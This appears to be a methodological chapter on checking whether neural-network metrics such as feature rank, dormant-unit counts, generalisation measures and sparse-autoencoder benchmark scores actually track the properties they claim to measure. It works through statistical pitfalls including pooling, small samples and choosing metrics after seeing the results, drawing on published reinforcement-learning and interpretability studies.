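The reply fails outside the range of the rough standard. Josiah Wedgwood, the English potter, measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them, at temperatures that would destroy an ordinary thermometer. He had no good reason to think that clay shrinks in proportion to temperature, and his estimates were too high. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool, but according to the NYU notes, Chang considers these no better established than Wedgwood's. Their main strength was that they agreed with one another. Regnault's comparisons reached only about 340°C, so they could not settle a dispute about kilns.

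Anyone who validates a mechanism metric on small networks and simple tasks, then relies on it in a large system where nobody has run the direct test, is in Wedgwood's position. Han's study shows how a good benchmark result can fail to carry over to another system. Han gave a language model the records of a run and asked whether one of the system's rules had failed. Deleting records that have no bearing on the question should not change the verdict. With one set of instructions, the verdict stayed the same in all 287 usable pairs from Han's benchmark, but in only 13 of 28 pairs from a system that other people had built. On that outside system, the model still correctly answered "unknown" in all 28 cases where Han had deleted the decisive record. Only part of the behaviour carried over, and nobody could have told from the benchmark results which part would fail. Han treats the result as evidence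 that a gap exists, not as an estimate of its size, because the tasks also differed and the 28 pairs came from only ten tasks.

Lyle and colleagues are similarly careful when they move from simple image tasks to 57 Atari games. Layer normalisation preserved plasticity on the simple tasks and improved agents' scores across the games, but they write that they can't definitively attribute the improvement to a smaller loss of plasticity. To support that claim, someone would have to pause the agents during the games, copy their weights and train the copies on random targets.

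## Measuring whether the metric separates the conditions

Suppose the researcher now has some networks that learn new targets quickly and some that learn them slowly, with direct tests showing which are which. To find out whether feature rank distinguishes the two groups, she compares their readings. She has to decide how to make the comparison before she sees the readings, because each choice she makes afterward is another way to get the result she hopes for by chance.

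### The calculation in order

Before she computes any readings, she writes down the claimed direction (plastic networks will have the higher feature rank) and a pass level for the metric. The pass level covers how well the metric must separate the groups, with how many runs, and in which settings. For example, she might require that a plastic network have the higher reading in at least 90% of comparisons, with five runs per group, in every game she tries. This pass level is a test of the metric, whereas the pass mark in the earlier examples was a test of one agent.

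Next she measures how much the metric varies while the property stays the same. She can recompute it on the same network with a new batch of inputs, and she can retrain the same agent from a different random seed. Changing the seed alone can make a visible difference. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) reports that three runs with the same encoder in the game Breakout differed by as many as 7 live units in a layer of 64.

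A rule from Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, turns this spread into a threshold. Let *s* be the standard deviation of five repeated readings. The difference between two single readings has a standard deviation of √2 · *s*, and because five readings give only a rough estimate of *s*, the usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to 2.78. Noise alone therefore produces a difference larger than

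2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*

only about 5% of the time. If repeated runs of one agent give feature ranks with a standard deviation of 4, she should ignore any difference of less than about 16 between two single agents.

Then she computes the separation. For two groups, the usual statistic is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of runs with the property that score above a threshold against the share of runs without it that do, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area equals the chance that a random run with the property scores higher than a random run without it, counting ties as half. It is 1 for perfect separation in the claimed direction, 0.5 when neither group tends to score higher, and 0 for perfect separation in reverse. For example, suppose three plastic networks have feature ranks of 41, 47 and 52, and three rigid ones have 38, 43 and 45. The plastic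 network has the higher rank in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. The AUC ignores the size of the differences and would be 1 even if every plastic network exceeded every rigid one by only a thousandth of a unit, so she also needs the spread.

When she has measured the property on a graded scale, she can use a rank correlation instead. Kendall's τ counts the pairs of networks that the metric and the property put in the same order, subtracts the pairs that they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Spearman's ρ replaces each value with its rank and computes an ordinary correlation on the ranks. Both run from −1 to +1, and neither changes if she takes the logarithm of the metric or multiplies it by a positive constant.

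Last, she checks the sign separately for each game, architecture or training method. A metric can have the expected sign in one game and the opposite sign in another, as Lyle and colleagues found for several proposed indicators of lost plasticity.

### What pooling can hide

The last step is easy to skip because pooling all the runs gives a larger sample. For example, a study might have six networks, three from each of two settings.

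| Setting | Readings | Property values | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 30 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | −1 |
| B | 40, 50, 60 | 1.5, 1.4, 1.3 | −1 |
| Both together | all six | all six | +0.72 |

Within each setting, a higher reading always goes with less of the property. But the pooled correlation is strongly positive because something about setting B raises both the readings and the property. Spearman's ρ for the pooled data is +0.54 and Kendall's τ is +0.20, since the nine pairs that cross the two settings agree with the claim and the six pairs within them do not. The pooled AUC is the most misleading. If the researcher calls a network plastic when its property value exceeds 1.1, all three plastic networks come from B and the AUC is a perfect 1.

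The pooled figure shows that networks from B score higher on the metric and have more of the property. But a user who already knows the setting wants to choose among the networks within it, and picking the one with the highest score would give her the worst network every time.

### The worst setting instead of the average

Researchers who study generalisation faced this problem on a large scale. A network's generalisation error is the gap between its error on new data and its error on its training data, and theorists have proposed dozens of measures that should rise with it, many computed from the network's weights. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, used Kendall's τ to judge how well such measures ranked many trained networks by generalisation error. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024)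 explains that a measure could get a high τ across all the networks even if it ranked them well when their learning rates differed but at random when their batch sizes differed.

As a partial remedy, Jiang and colleagues computed τ among networks that differ in only one hyperparameter (a choice the designer makes before training, such as the learning rate) and then averaged the results. According to *Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions* (2023), which uses the same method, the aim is to find out whether a hyperparameter is influencing both the measure and the error. Averaging still pools the results, however, so a measure with a τ of +1 in nine settings and −1 in the tenth averages +0.8.

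Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, replaced the average with the worst case. They define an environment as a pair of training recipes that are identical except for one hyperparameter, for example a network two blocks deep and the same network three blocks deep. They train ten networks with each recipe, which gives 100 pairs, and ask in each pair whether the measure *C* and the generalisation error *G* change in the same direction. The sign-error is

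SE = ½ · E[1 − sgn(*G*′ − *G*) · sgn(*C*′ − *C*)],

where sgn is +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall, and E is the average over the pairs. Each pair that the measure orders correctly contributes 0 and each pair that it orders wrongly contributes 1, so the sign-error is simply the share it gets wrong. If all the networks from one recipe generalise worse than all those from the other, this share is one minus the AUC. A measure's robust sign-error is its largest sign-error in any environment.

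Before scoring anything, they discard pairs whose generalisation errors are too close to tell apart on a test set of 10,000 images, and give more weight to pairs that differ clearly. This check that the property differs removed most comparisons between narrower and wider networks, leaving 328 of 4,000 environments, because width barely affected their generalisation.

The study tested 24 measures on about 10,000 networks, trained on two sets of small images, with varying depth, width, learning rate and amount of training data. Every measure predicted the wrong direction for all the pairs in at least one environment. Some of them did well on average, so the averages hid total failures. The results for each hyperparameter are more useful than the overall verdict. Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would reduce the error, but a few that depend on the overall size of the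 weights sometimes rose with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. Many measures failed in most environments when the depth changed. One measure, based on how much the weights can be randomly disturbed before the network starts making mistakes, worked well for a change from three blocks to four but failed completely for a change from four to five, and nearly all its failures came from one of the two image sets.

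Taking the maximum over many environments is a harsh standard, and adding environments makes it harsher, because even a good measure will probably fail somewhere. Dziugaite and colleagues also report the sign-error that each measure stays below in 90% of environments, and they do not require a measure to survive every conceivable change. In a separate test, many measures helped to predict the size of the error even in the worst setting. A measure with a robust sign-error of 1 can therefore still be useful, but anyone using it as a criterion has to know where it failed and whether their own case is similar. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) applied the method to networks that read medical images and again found many measures that failed completely for at least one pair of groups.

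Even with only a few settings, it helps to look at each one, as an example from reinforcement learning shows. In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) studied causal emergence, an estimate of how much a network's activations together predict about their own future beyond what the separate parts predict. They scored how far its changes over training pointed toward higher reward, on a scale from −1 to +1. With ten runs for each combination of algorithm and architecture, the score was positive in five environments, from 0.35 for a simulated walker to 1.00 for a lunar lander. In Crafter, a survival game that requires long-term planning, it was −0.95. The six scores average 0.46, which is far from both extremes. Pigozzi and Levin report the reversal and suggest, after the fact, that agents may spend more time exploring early on in Crafter.

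They also found that in all six environments, including Crafter, early readings of causal emergence predicted an agent's final reward better than any single standard measure. The two results are compatible because they trained a separate predictor for each environment, and a predictor trained on final rewards from Crafter can learn the direction of the relation there.

### What a few runs can establish

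Training runs use a lot of compute, so researchers often compare only three plastic networks with three non-plastic ones. If a metric is unrelated to plasticity, there are 20 equally likely ways to assign three of the six readings to the plastic networks, and in one of them those networks have the three highest readings. A perfect separation in the claimed direction therefore arises by chance 1 time in 20. With five networks in each group, the chance falls to 1 in 252.

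| Runs per group | Chance of perfect separation as claimed | Chance in either direction | Chance that at least one of 20 metrics separates as claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1 in 70 | 1 in 35 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 in 252 | 1 in 126 | 0.08 |

The second column applies if she fixed the direction in advance, and the third if she would have accepted a separation in either direction. The AUC of 0.78 in the earlier example is weaker evidence than it looks, because an unrelated metric would do at least as well in 4 of the 20 arrangements.

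The last column shows what happens when she tries 20 metrics and reports the best. If the metrics are independent, the chance that all 20 fail to separate three against three is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.64. Metrics computed from the same activations usually aren't independent, which lowers the probability of a success, but it stays above 1 in 20 unless they are all equivalent.

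Additional settings help as much as additional runs. If she names one metric in advance, perfect separation of three runs against three in each of two games would happen by chance only 1 time in 400. Additional snapshots of the same run do not help in this way, because ten saved copies of one agent share its starting weights and most of its history. For this purpose, they are closer to one run than to ten.

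### Choosing the metric after seeing the results

Guiducci, Rizzo and Dimitri (2025), in *Toward Explainable Offline RL*, chose their metrics after the fact. They studied Decision Transformers, agents that learn from recordings of earlier attempts to predict the next action in a sequence, given the total reward the user wants. They compared the standard agent with two versions that had an added training objective imitating curiosity, using four simulated robots that have to walk, hop or run.

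For each robot, they computed three metrics from the agent's embeddings, its first internal representations of what it observes. Covariance trace is the embeddings' total variance, the L2 norm is their average length, and cosine similarity is how closely their directions match. They correlated each metric with the agents' scores and reported the most predictive one for each robot, which gave the first correlation in the table. They interpret the different patterns as evidence that curiosity produces representations suited to each task.

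| Robot | Metric chosen | Correlation with score | Chance of one at least as strong from an unrelated metric | Correlation on the second data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Covariance trace | −0.91 | 28% | +0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | Covariance trace | +0.85 | 35% | +0.25 |
| Hopper | Cosine similarity | +0.66 | 54% | +0.97 |
| Walker2d | Cosine similarity | −0.95 | 20% | −0.93 |

Each of these strong correlations rests on only three points, one for each version of the agent. With three points, correlations close to +1 or −1 are more common than correlations near zero, even between unrelated quantities. The fourth column gives the probability that a single metric would show a correlation this strong by chance, assuming that readings and scores are both normally distributed. Picking the best of several metrics makes a strong correlation even more likely. Covariance trace and L2 norm are almost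 the same measurement here (for the standard Ant agent, the norm squared is 621 and the trace is 620.76), so there were effectively two metrics to choose from. If neither were related to the score, the better one would still reach a correlation of 0.90 or more in absolute value about half the time.

The three Ant agents' scores averaged 88.8, 90.5 and 89.0, with standard deviations of 3.6 to 5.8 across five training seeds, so it also isn't clear that the versions differ in performance. Guiducci and colleagues report that the metrics differ significantly between versions, often with *p* below 0.001. But they describe taking embeddings from the best-performing model in each case and collecting them three times. These repeats show that the same network can be measured consistently, but not whether another training run would give a similar value.

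The claim needs to be tested on fresh data, and the paper's appendix has some. It reports the same metrics for agents trained on a second, noisier set of recordings. The last column of the table gives the correlations computed from those published averages. The sign reverses for Ant, the correlation nearly disappears for HalfCheetah, and both cosine similarity results hold up. Three points are too few to establish or refute a pattern, and the recordings changed along with the runs. Still, the two cosine similarity results are the ones worth testing with more agents. They couldn't have been identified from the first data set alone, because Ant had the second-strongest correlation of the four there.

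A researcher who wants to choose a metric by its results can hold out some of her runs, choose the metric on the rest, and test it once on the held-out runs. If she chooses a different metric for each environment, she needs held-out runs in each. She also needs a rule, written beforehand, for which metric and which sign to use in a new environment, because without one she can't apply her four findings to a fifth robot.

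### An audit of metrics for sparse autoencoders

Chanin's audit applies nearly all of these checks to metrics that researchers already use to make decisions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a language model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a learned list of thousands. Each direction has a latent, a number that gives its strength for the current input, and researchers hope each latent corresponds to one recognisable concept. Nobody knows which directions a language model uses, so researchers compare SAE designs by indirect scores, most from a test suite called SAEBench. Chanin, who co-authored SAEBench, examined six of its measures of overall quality.

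Two of them, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), did badly. SCR deliberately creates the confusion between doctors and men from the translation example. The tester trains a probe to recognise a profession from texts in which profession and gender always go together, so that the probe can rely on either. She then zeroes the *N* latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. TPP uses four probes, each for a different profession. The tester zeroes the *N* latents that matter most to one probe, and the score is that probe's loss of accuracy minus the average loss of the other three. A good SAE should score highly on both metrics, because it should keep separate concepts in separate latents. The standard setting for both is *N* = 10.

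Chanin measured reseed noise by running each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. He compared the scores with the truth by training 35 SAEs on artificial activations whose true directions he knew. He also followed four SAEs of clearly different designs through 1.5 billion tokens of text to see whether scores improve with training. The table gives the results for the two metrics at a small and a large *N*.

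| Metric | Mean over five seeds | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true quality | Trend in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 | +0.65 | Falls for two of four SAEs |
| SCR, *N* = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 | −0.64 | Falls for all four |
| TPP, *N* = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 | −0.03 | Rises for all four |
| TPP, *N* = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 | +0.60 | Falls for all four |

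At its standard setting, TPP's smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself, so a single comparison between two similar SAEs is mostly noise. By contrast, sae-probes, which trains probes on a few latents for 113 classification tasks, had a mean score of 0.800 and could reliably detect differences as small as 0.008. The noise pattern was much the same on three other SAEs, two of them from other language model families.

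To compare benchmark scores with the truth, Chanin used SynthSAEBench-16k, a synthetic model he had helped to develop. It has 16,384 features, each with a random direction. Some features are arranged in trees, so that a specific feature can be active only when a more general one is. Each artificial activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the few active features. The SAEs have 4,096 latents and are trained without access to the true directions. Their true quality is the average cosine similarity between their learned directions and the true ones, under the best one-to-one matching. The correlations in the table are Spearman's ρ between this quality and the benchmark score.

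Whether SCR rises or falls with SAE quality depends on *N*, a setting that is supposed to be a detail. At *N* = 10, better SAEs score higher, but from *N* = 50 upwards they score lower. Even at *N* = 10, a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true directions scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP failed a control in which Chanin ran it on features too rare for the SAEs to have a latent for. On these features the score should be unrelated to SAE quality, but it tracked true quality more closely (+0.42 at *N* = 10 and +0.71 at *N* = 500) than on the features it was supposed to measure.

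Chanin then varied the synthetic model, for instance by making features active more often or their strengths more variable. SCR's correlation with true quality at *N* = 10 was +0.90 in one variation, +0.30 in another and −0.10 in a third. Each variation had only five trained SAEs and one random seed for the tasks. Five items in random order reach a Spearman correlation of +0.90 or more 1 time in 24, and −0.10 from five items can't be distinguished from zero or from a moderate positive correlation. Chanin therefore goes too far when he says the swing is far larger than sampling noise could explain and counts the −0.10 as a negative correlation. He does acknowledge among the limitations that the swing mixes real differences between the models with noise from the single seed. The change of sign between *N* = 10 and *N* = 500 is much better evidence, because it comes from 35 SAEs and three seeds.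 But those 35 come from five architectures at seven levels of sparsity, and a correlation across all of them could differ from the one within a single architecture, as in the pooling example.

The training test assumes that an SAE gets better as it trains, which the steady fall in reconstruction error supports. TPP declined for all four SAEs at *N* = 50 and above, by 0.021 to 0.048 per billion tokens at *N* = 50 and by 0.026 to 0.062 at *N* = 500. Chanin writes in his introduction that TPP gets worse with training at standard settings, but by his own slopes it rose for every SAE at *N* = 10. One possible reason for the difference is that training concentrates each concept in fewer latents, so zeroing 500 of them also damages the other three probes. If so, the flaw is in the large setting rather than in the idea behind the test. But TPP follows true quality only at large *N* and improves with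 training only at small *N*, so no setting passes both checks.

SCR and TPP also failed to distinguish between similar designs, which is the comparison SAE developers mostly need to make. Chanin trained four close variants of one design from three seeds each and divided the variation in every score into differences between variants, differences between seeds, and fluctuation during a run. In his simulations of pure noise, differences between variants made up more than 20% of the variation less than once in a thousand trials. Only 7 of 34 scores exceeded that level. The share was 9% for SCR at *N* = 10 and 10% for TPP. On each metric, a different variant scored highest for each of the three seeds, though Chanin points out that this would happen 38% of the time if the winners were random.

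Synthetic ground truth has limits that more seeds would not remove. The artificial activations have the theory behind SAEs built into them, since they are sums of a few fixed directions. Two of the six metrics need real text or a real language model, so Chanin could not test them this way. He also scores true quality in two ways, by the match between directions and by whether latents are active at the right moments. As SAEs become less sparse, the first score tends to hold steady or rise while the second mostly falls. He counts a metric as successful if it tracks either score, which gives each metric two chances to pass.

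His check with broken SAEs needs no ground truth. He shuffled a working SAE's output directions so that each latent contributed the wrong one. SCR dropped from 0.208 to −0.002. TPP dropped from 0.046 to 0.004, although its standard deviation on the intact SAE was 0.029. Sae-probes, the most reliable metric in the audit, stayed at 0.881 because it uses only the latents, not their output directions. A developer who tested the metrics only on intact and broken SAEs would have kept SCR and rejected sae-probes.

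## Feature rank and dormant units as signs of lost plasticity

Chanin could check his metrics against SAEs whose true quality he had measured. Plasticity researchers can do the same with trained agents, because they can copy a network at any point and test how well the copy learns random targets. They usually substitute two measurements that are easier to compute, feature rank and the share of dormant units. Both tend to worsen during training, as does plasticity, so comparing networks that lost plasticity with networks that kept it gives better evidence that the metrics track plasticity than following one network through training.

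### Computing rank and dormancy

To compute feature rank, a researcher passes *N* inputs through the network and records the *D* activations of the last hidden layer for each one. The result is a table with *N* rows and *D* columns. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds a set of perpendicular directions in this table and gives each one a singular value σ, which measures how far the activations extend along it. Counting every direction with a σ above zero would include directions that contain only noise, so researchers use softer counts. With the singular values in descending order, the srank is

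srank = the smallest *k* for which (σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_D) ≥ 1 − δ.

The usual δ is 0.01, so srank is the number of directions needed to cover 99% of the total. The entropy-based effective rank needs no threshold. It converts the singular values into shares, *p*ᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_D), and then takes

effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

This equals *D* when all the shares are equal and 1 when a single direction has the whole share. A third version, the approximate rank, replaces σ with σ² in the srank formula. The three versions can give different answers about which of two networks has the higher rank, as these invented layers of four units show.

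| Singular values | srank | Effective rank | Approximate rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 1, 0.1 | 3 | 2.37 | 2 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.21 | 3 |

The second layer has the higher srank and approximate rank because it needs its weak directions to reach the 99% threshold. The first has the higher effective rank because its second direction is strong. Readers also have to check which formula a paper uses, because *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) calls srank "effective rank".

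The versions agree better than this in real agents, but not closely. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) tracked five rank metrics through the training of game-playing and simulated-robot agents and correlated each pair within each run. The average correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. Metrics that depend only on the relative sizes of the singular values formed one cluster, and metrics that count singular values above a fixed size formed another. Srank fell in the first cluster for simulated-robot agents with tanh activations and in the second for all other agents. Because these are correlations over time, some of the agreement may arise only because all the metrics fall during training.

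The dormancy score compares a unit's average activation with the average for its layer. For unit *i* in a layer of *H* units with activations *h*,

*s*ᵢ = E|*h*ᵢ| / ((1/*H*) Σⱼ E|*h*ⱼ|),

where E is the average over inputs. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. Take five units with average activations of 4.0, 3.0, 2.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The layer's mean is 2.0, so the scores are 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.45 and 0.05. At τ = 0.5, which Qiu, He and colleagues (2026) use in *PRIME*, a study of drone control, two of the five units are dormant. At τ = 0.01, the choice of Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, none are. Percentages of dormant units from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the thresholds match. Halving every activation in the layer would leave all the scores unchanged.

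### The case for the two metrics

The case for rank began with offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. As Gulcehre and colleagues recount, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues found that the srank of such agents' last hidden layer collapsed, and that in a significant fraction of Atari games the collapse was associated with worse play. These agents learn by bootstrapping, so the targets for their estimates come partly from their own earlier estimates. In simplified linear and kernel models, Kumar and colleagues showed that repeatedly training a network on its own outputs discards directions, leaving it with fewer than it needs to fit later targets. As a remedy, they proposed an extra training term that rewards high rank. They did not explicitly claim that low rank causes poor play, but readers could easily infer it from the collapse, the explanation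 and the proposed remedy.

Sokar and colleagues argued in 2023 that dormant units are a sign of lost plasticity, reporting that they accumulate in agents whose targets keep changing. For example, the ReLU activation function replaces negative sums with zero, so a unit whose sum is negative for every input always outputs zero and receives no gradient. Training can't revive it directly, and as more units become dormant, the network has fewer left to learn with. The paper's method, ReDo, periodically resets the dormant units.

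Lyle and colleagues describe a clear case of this mechanism. They trained a small network to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, then repeatedly drew new random labels and continued training from the current weights. With the Adam optimiser at its default settings, most of the ReLU units soon stopped responding, and the network could not learn a task that a freshly initialised network would have solved perfectly.

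The cause was the way Adam sets its step size. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, and the second average adapts much more slowly. Suppose the gradient keeps its direction but becomes a hundred times larger when the labels change. At the usual settings (decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999), after ten steps the numerator has grown about 65-fold and the denominator only tenfold, so the steps are about 6.5 times their normal size. Steps that large can push units permanently below zero. When Lyle and colleagues made the second average adapt faster and enlarged a small constant in the denominator, the network avoided the collapse. A count of dead units should pass this sort of test, since the networks differed only in their optimiser settings.

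### 128 agents and four statistics

The same paper contains the broadest test of these metrics against measured plasticity. Lyle and colleagues adapted the design that Dziugaite and colleagues used for measures of generalisation. They trained 128 DQN agents on the image tasks, varying the task, the image collection, the optimiser and the random seed. The tasks were the basic matching task, one with randomised labels and one that rewarded only a single class. During training they measured each agent's plasticity and recorded four statistics: feature rank, the sparsity of the activations, the size of the weights and the rank of the weight matrices.

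Lyle and colleagues found that each statistic correlated positively with plasticity in one learning problem and negatively in another. For feature rank and sparsity, the sign depended on how the task gave rewards. For weight size and weight rank, it depended on the images. Larger weights went with greater loss of plasticity on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and with slightly less loss on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In many of the problems there was no correlation, and they note that the correlations were quite weak throughout.

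The reversals are less surprising because the correlations are weak. Suppose a statistic had a true correlation of 0.1 with plasticity everywhere, and 64 of the 128 agents saw each image collection. Sampling error alone would then give the two groups correlations of opposite sign about a third of the time. Dividing the agents by reward structure as well gives further chances to find a reversal. The weak correlations are therefore the firmer result, because nobody could use a statistic to choose between agents if its correlation with plasticity is near zero, whatever the sign.

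Lyle and colleagues designed the experiment to test explanations of plasticity loss. They assume that a cause of plasticity loss should correlate with it consistently across experimental conditions, so a quantity whose correlation changes sign can't be the cause. This assumption is somewhat too strong, because dead units could reduce plasticity in every task and still correlate positively with it in one, if something else in that task both silenced units and preserved plasticity. Such a reversal would undermine the metric more than the explanation, since using the metric requires a dependable sign but not a causal link. Lyle and colleagues accept that a correlation can be useful for diagnosis even when it isn't causal. Their results suggest that rank or sparsity could be used for diagnosis only within one kind of task, where someone has already checked the sign.

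The memorisation experiment suggests a reason for the inconsistency. A network can lose plasticity in more than one way, and a count of dead units can detect only the losses that involve dead units.

### Low rank without loss, and loss without low rank

In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) found that rank can fall while a network stays plastic, and that a network can lose plasticity while its rank holds steady or rises. Neither should happen if rank measures plasticity. They trained networks on 1,280 handwritten digits and periodically shuffled the labels. Each shuffle creates an equally difficult task, so they counted a network as losing plasticity if its end-of-task error kept rising from one task to the next. They varied only the activation function and ran each one 30 times.

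Networks with ReLU lost plasticity, as did those with leaky ReLU, a version that lets a little of the negative signal through. Networks with tanh kept their plasticity even though their rank fell. In a second experiment, Lewandowski and colleagues added the training term that Kumar and colleagues had proposed for keeping rank high. With leaky ReLU, the rank rose between the fifth and tenth tasks, as intended, but so did the error. Rewarding these networks for high rank would therefore have raised their rank without stopping the loss of plasticity.

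Dormancy also failed as a general explanation. Each of the four explanations examined (feature rank, dormant units, update size and weight size) had a trend that disagreed with the trend in error for at least one activation function. The setting is deliberately small. The digits are so easy to separate that a linear network can solve every task, and on the full collection tanh networks lose plasticity too. One valid case is enough for a counterexample, but these results don't show how often rank is misleading in larger systems.

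Moalla and colleagues studied proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that trains an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate future reward. To test plasticity directly, they gave copies of each network a fixed amount of training and measured how well the copies could reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network. In the game Phoenix, both networks got worse at this. The actor's rank eventually collapsed, but the critic's was still high when the agent's play failed, so monitoring the critic's rank would not have revealed its loss of plasticity.

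### Rank as a guide to performance

Gulcehre and colleagues tested rank in offline learning, where the argument for it began, under a much wider range of conditions. With one algorithm, small batches of data and a few learning rates, they reproduced the positive relation between srank and performance on Atari games. When they added more kinds of model and a wider range of settings, the relation disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed rank played as well as the best agents from the narrower experiments, and some with high rank played badly.

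Two nuisance factors had especially large effects on srank. Replacing ReLU with tanh raised it by about 67, and lowering the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00003 reduced it by about 54. A difference of 20 between two agents with different activation functions is therefore very weak evidence about either agent.

Pooling networks with the two activation functions can even reverse the sign of the relationship between rank and score. In the game Asterix, ReLU networks in the top 5% by rank scored 0.110 higher on a normalised scale than other ReLU networks, and tanh networks in the top 5% scored 0.020 higher than other tanh networks. When both kinds were combined, the top 5% scored 0.031 lower than the rest. This could happen if the top of the combined list consists mainly of tanh networks that score poorly for reasons unrelated to rank. Gulcehre and colleagues checked their correlations for this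 pattern, known as Simpson's paradox, and concluded that it did not affect them. Their Asterix figures look very much like it, although the cut-off for the top 5% presumably differs between the separate and combined groups.

Learning rate creates a subtler problem, because a low rank can have opposite causes. Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases in the training of an offline DQN with ReLU units:

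1. The srank drops within a handful of updates, sometimes to a single digit, while the agent learns simple behaviour. Performance doesn't suffer.
2. The srank rises and levels off as the agent learns behaviour that earns high scores.
3. The srank collapses again, often to 1, many units die, and performance usually falls.

An agent with a very low learning rate may still be in the first phase when training ends, while one with a high rate has already reached the third, and both have low ranks. In Ice Hockey, where the recordings came from a poor player and contain mostly random moves, the agent never left the first phase. Its low rank reflects the recordings and need not mean that the network lost its ability to learn. Seeing the whole curve helps distinguish these cases, because a second fall after a rise looks different from a rank that never rose. It is therefore reasonable to monitor rank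 during a run, provided that the architecture and settings stay fixed.

Gulcehre and colleagues also used the metrics as criteria. They trained agents with 12 learning rates on nine games and chose one rate for each game without looking at the scores, either by the highest srank or by the fewest dead units. The table gives the average regret, which measures how far the chosen agent falls short of the best available one. (One sentence in the paper describes the scale the other way round, but its conclusions treat lower as better.)

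| Rule for choosing the learning rate | Regret after 2 million steps | Regret after 20 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Highest srank | 0.24 ± 0.12 | 0.40 ± 0.07 |
| Fewest dead units | 0.45 ± 0.11 | 0.25 ± 0.12 |

Rank appears to be the better guide early on, and dead units later, when most of the ranks have collapsed. But the uncertainties are standard errors over five seeds, and if the estimates are independent, each difference between the two rules is less than 1.5 times its standard error. The setting was also favourable to the metrics, because Gulcehre and colleagues had already seen a strong correlation with performance there. They conclude that neither metric is reliable for choosing agents unless the user controls the other factors.

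Feature rank and the number of dead units are not independent measures either. If η of a layer's *D* units are dead, its srank can't exceed *D* − η, so in the third phase both metrics largely reflect the same event. Their agreement there is closer to what Campbell and Fiske call reliability than to validity.

### Whether return can stand in for plasticity

All of these offline results concern return, the total reward an agent collects when it plays after training. They are a fair test of the claim that rank collapse leads to poor play, but only indirect evidence about plasticity, because return also depends on many other things.

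Gulcehre and colleagues trained some agents by behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded player. These agents kept a much higher rank than the DQN agents but earned less reward. This is almost no evidence about plasticity, because an imitator can do little better than the player it copies, however easily its network could learn something new. In a more informative comparison, they froze a partly trained agent and let a copy keep learning from the data the original generated. With some learning methods, the copy's rank rose while its performance still dropped. But the copy may have played worse because it never got to test its own decisions, so a direct test on random targets would be needed to tell whether its plasticity had changed.

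Return is a better proxy for plasticity when the task changes repeatedly and the researcher measures how quickly the agent recovers after each change. Average return over the whole run mixes recovery with skill. Comparing the agent with a fresh network that faces the same change improves the proxy further, because it controls for task difficulty.

### Collapse in agents that learn from their own play

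The strongest recent support for both metrics comes from agents that train on their own fresh experience. Moalla and colleagues trained PPO agents on six Atari games and on simulated robots. The actor's rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of eight robot settings. To speed this up, they had the agents make more passes over each batch of experience, which doesn't change the behaviour they could ideally reach. Rank then fell sooner, and performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four robot tasks.

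At that point nearly every unit in the actor's last hidden layer was dead. The actor's output depended only on constant terms, so it gave the same action probabilities whatever was on the screen. Its ability to fit new targets fell sharply around the same time and didn't recover. In these agents, rank, plasticity and performance all collapsed around the time the units died, much as one would expect from the original case for the metrics.

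PPO limits how far each update may change the action probabilities. Moalla and colleagues measured how badly agents broke this limit, and found that the size of the breach was linked to feature rank only at very low ranks, which for Atari seemed to mean single digits in a layer of 512 units. In healthier networks, where rank was high, they found no significant correlation.

Their interventions suggest the same. One penalised changes in the last hidden layer from one version of the actor to the next. Rank rose, the number of dead units fell, the networks fitted new targets better, and performance no longer collapsed in the games Phoenix and Name This Game. In another, the actor and critic shared all their layers except the last. This lowered the highest ranks and raised the lowest, so that agents clustered at low but not trivial ranks, and performance again held up in both games. Both interventions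 prevented very low ranks in these games, although they moved the high ranks in opposite directions. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, sharing layers reduced rank to very low values, and performance fell too.

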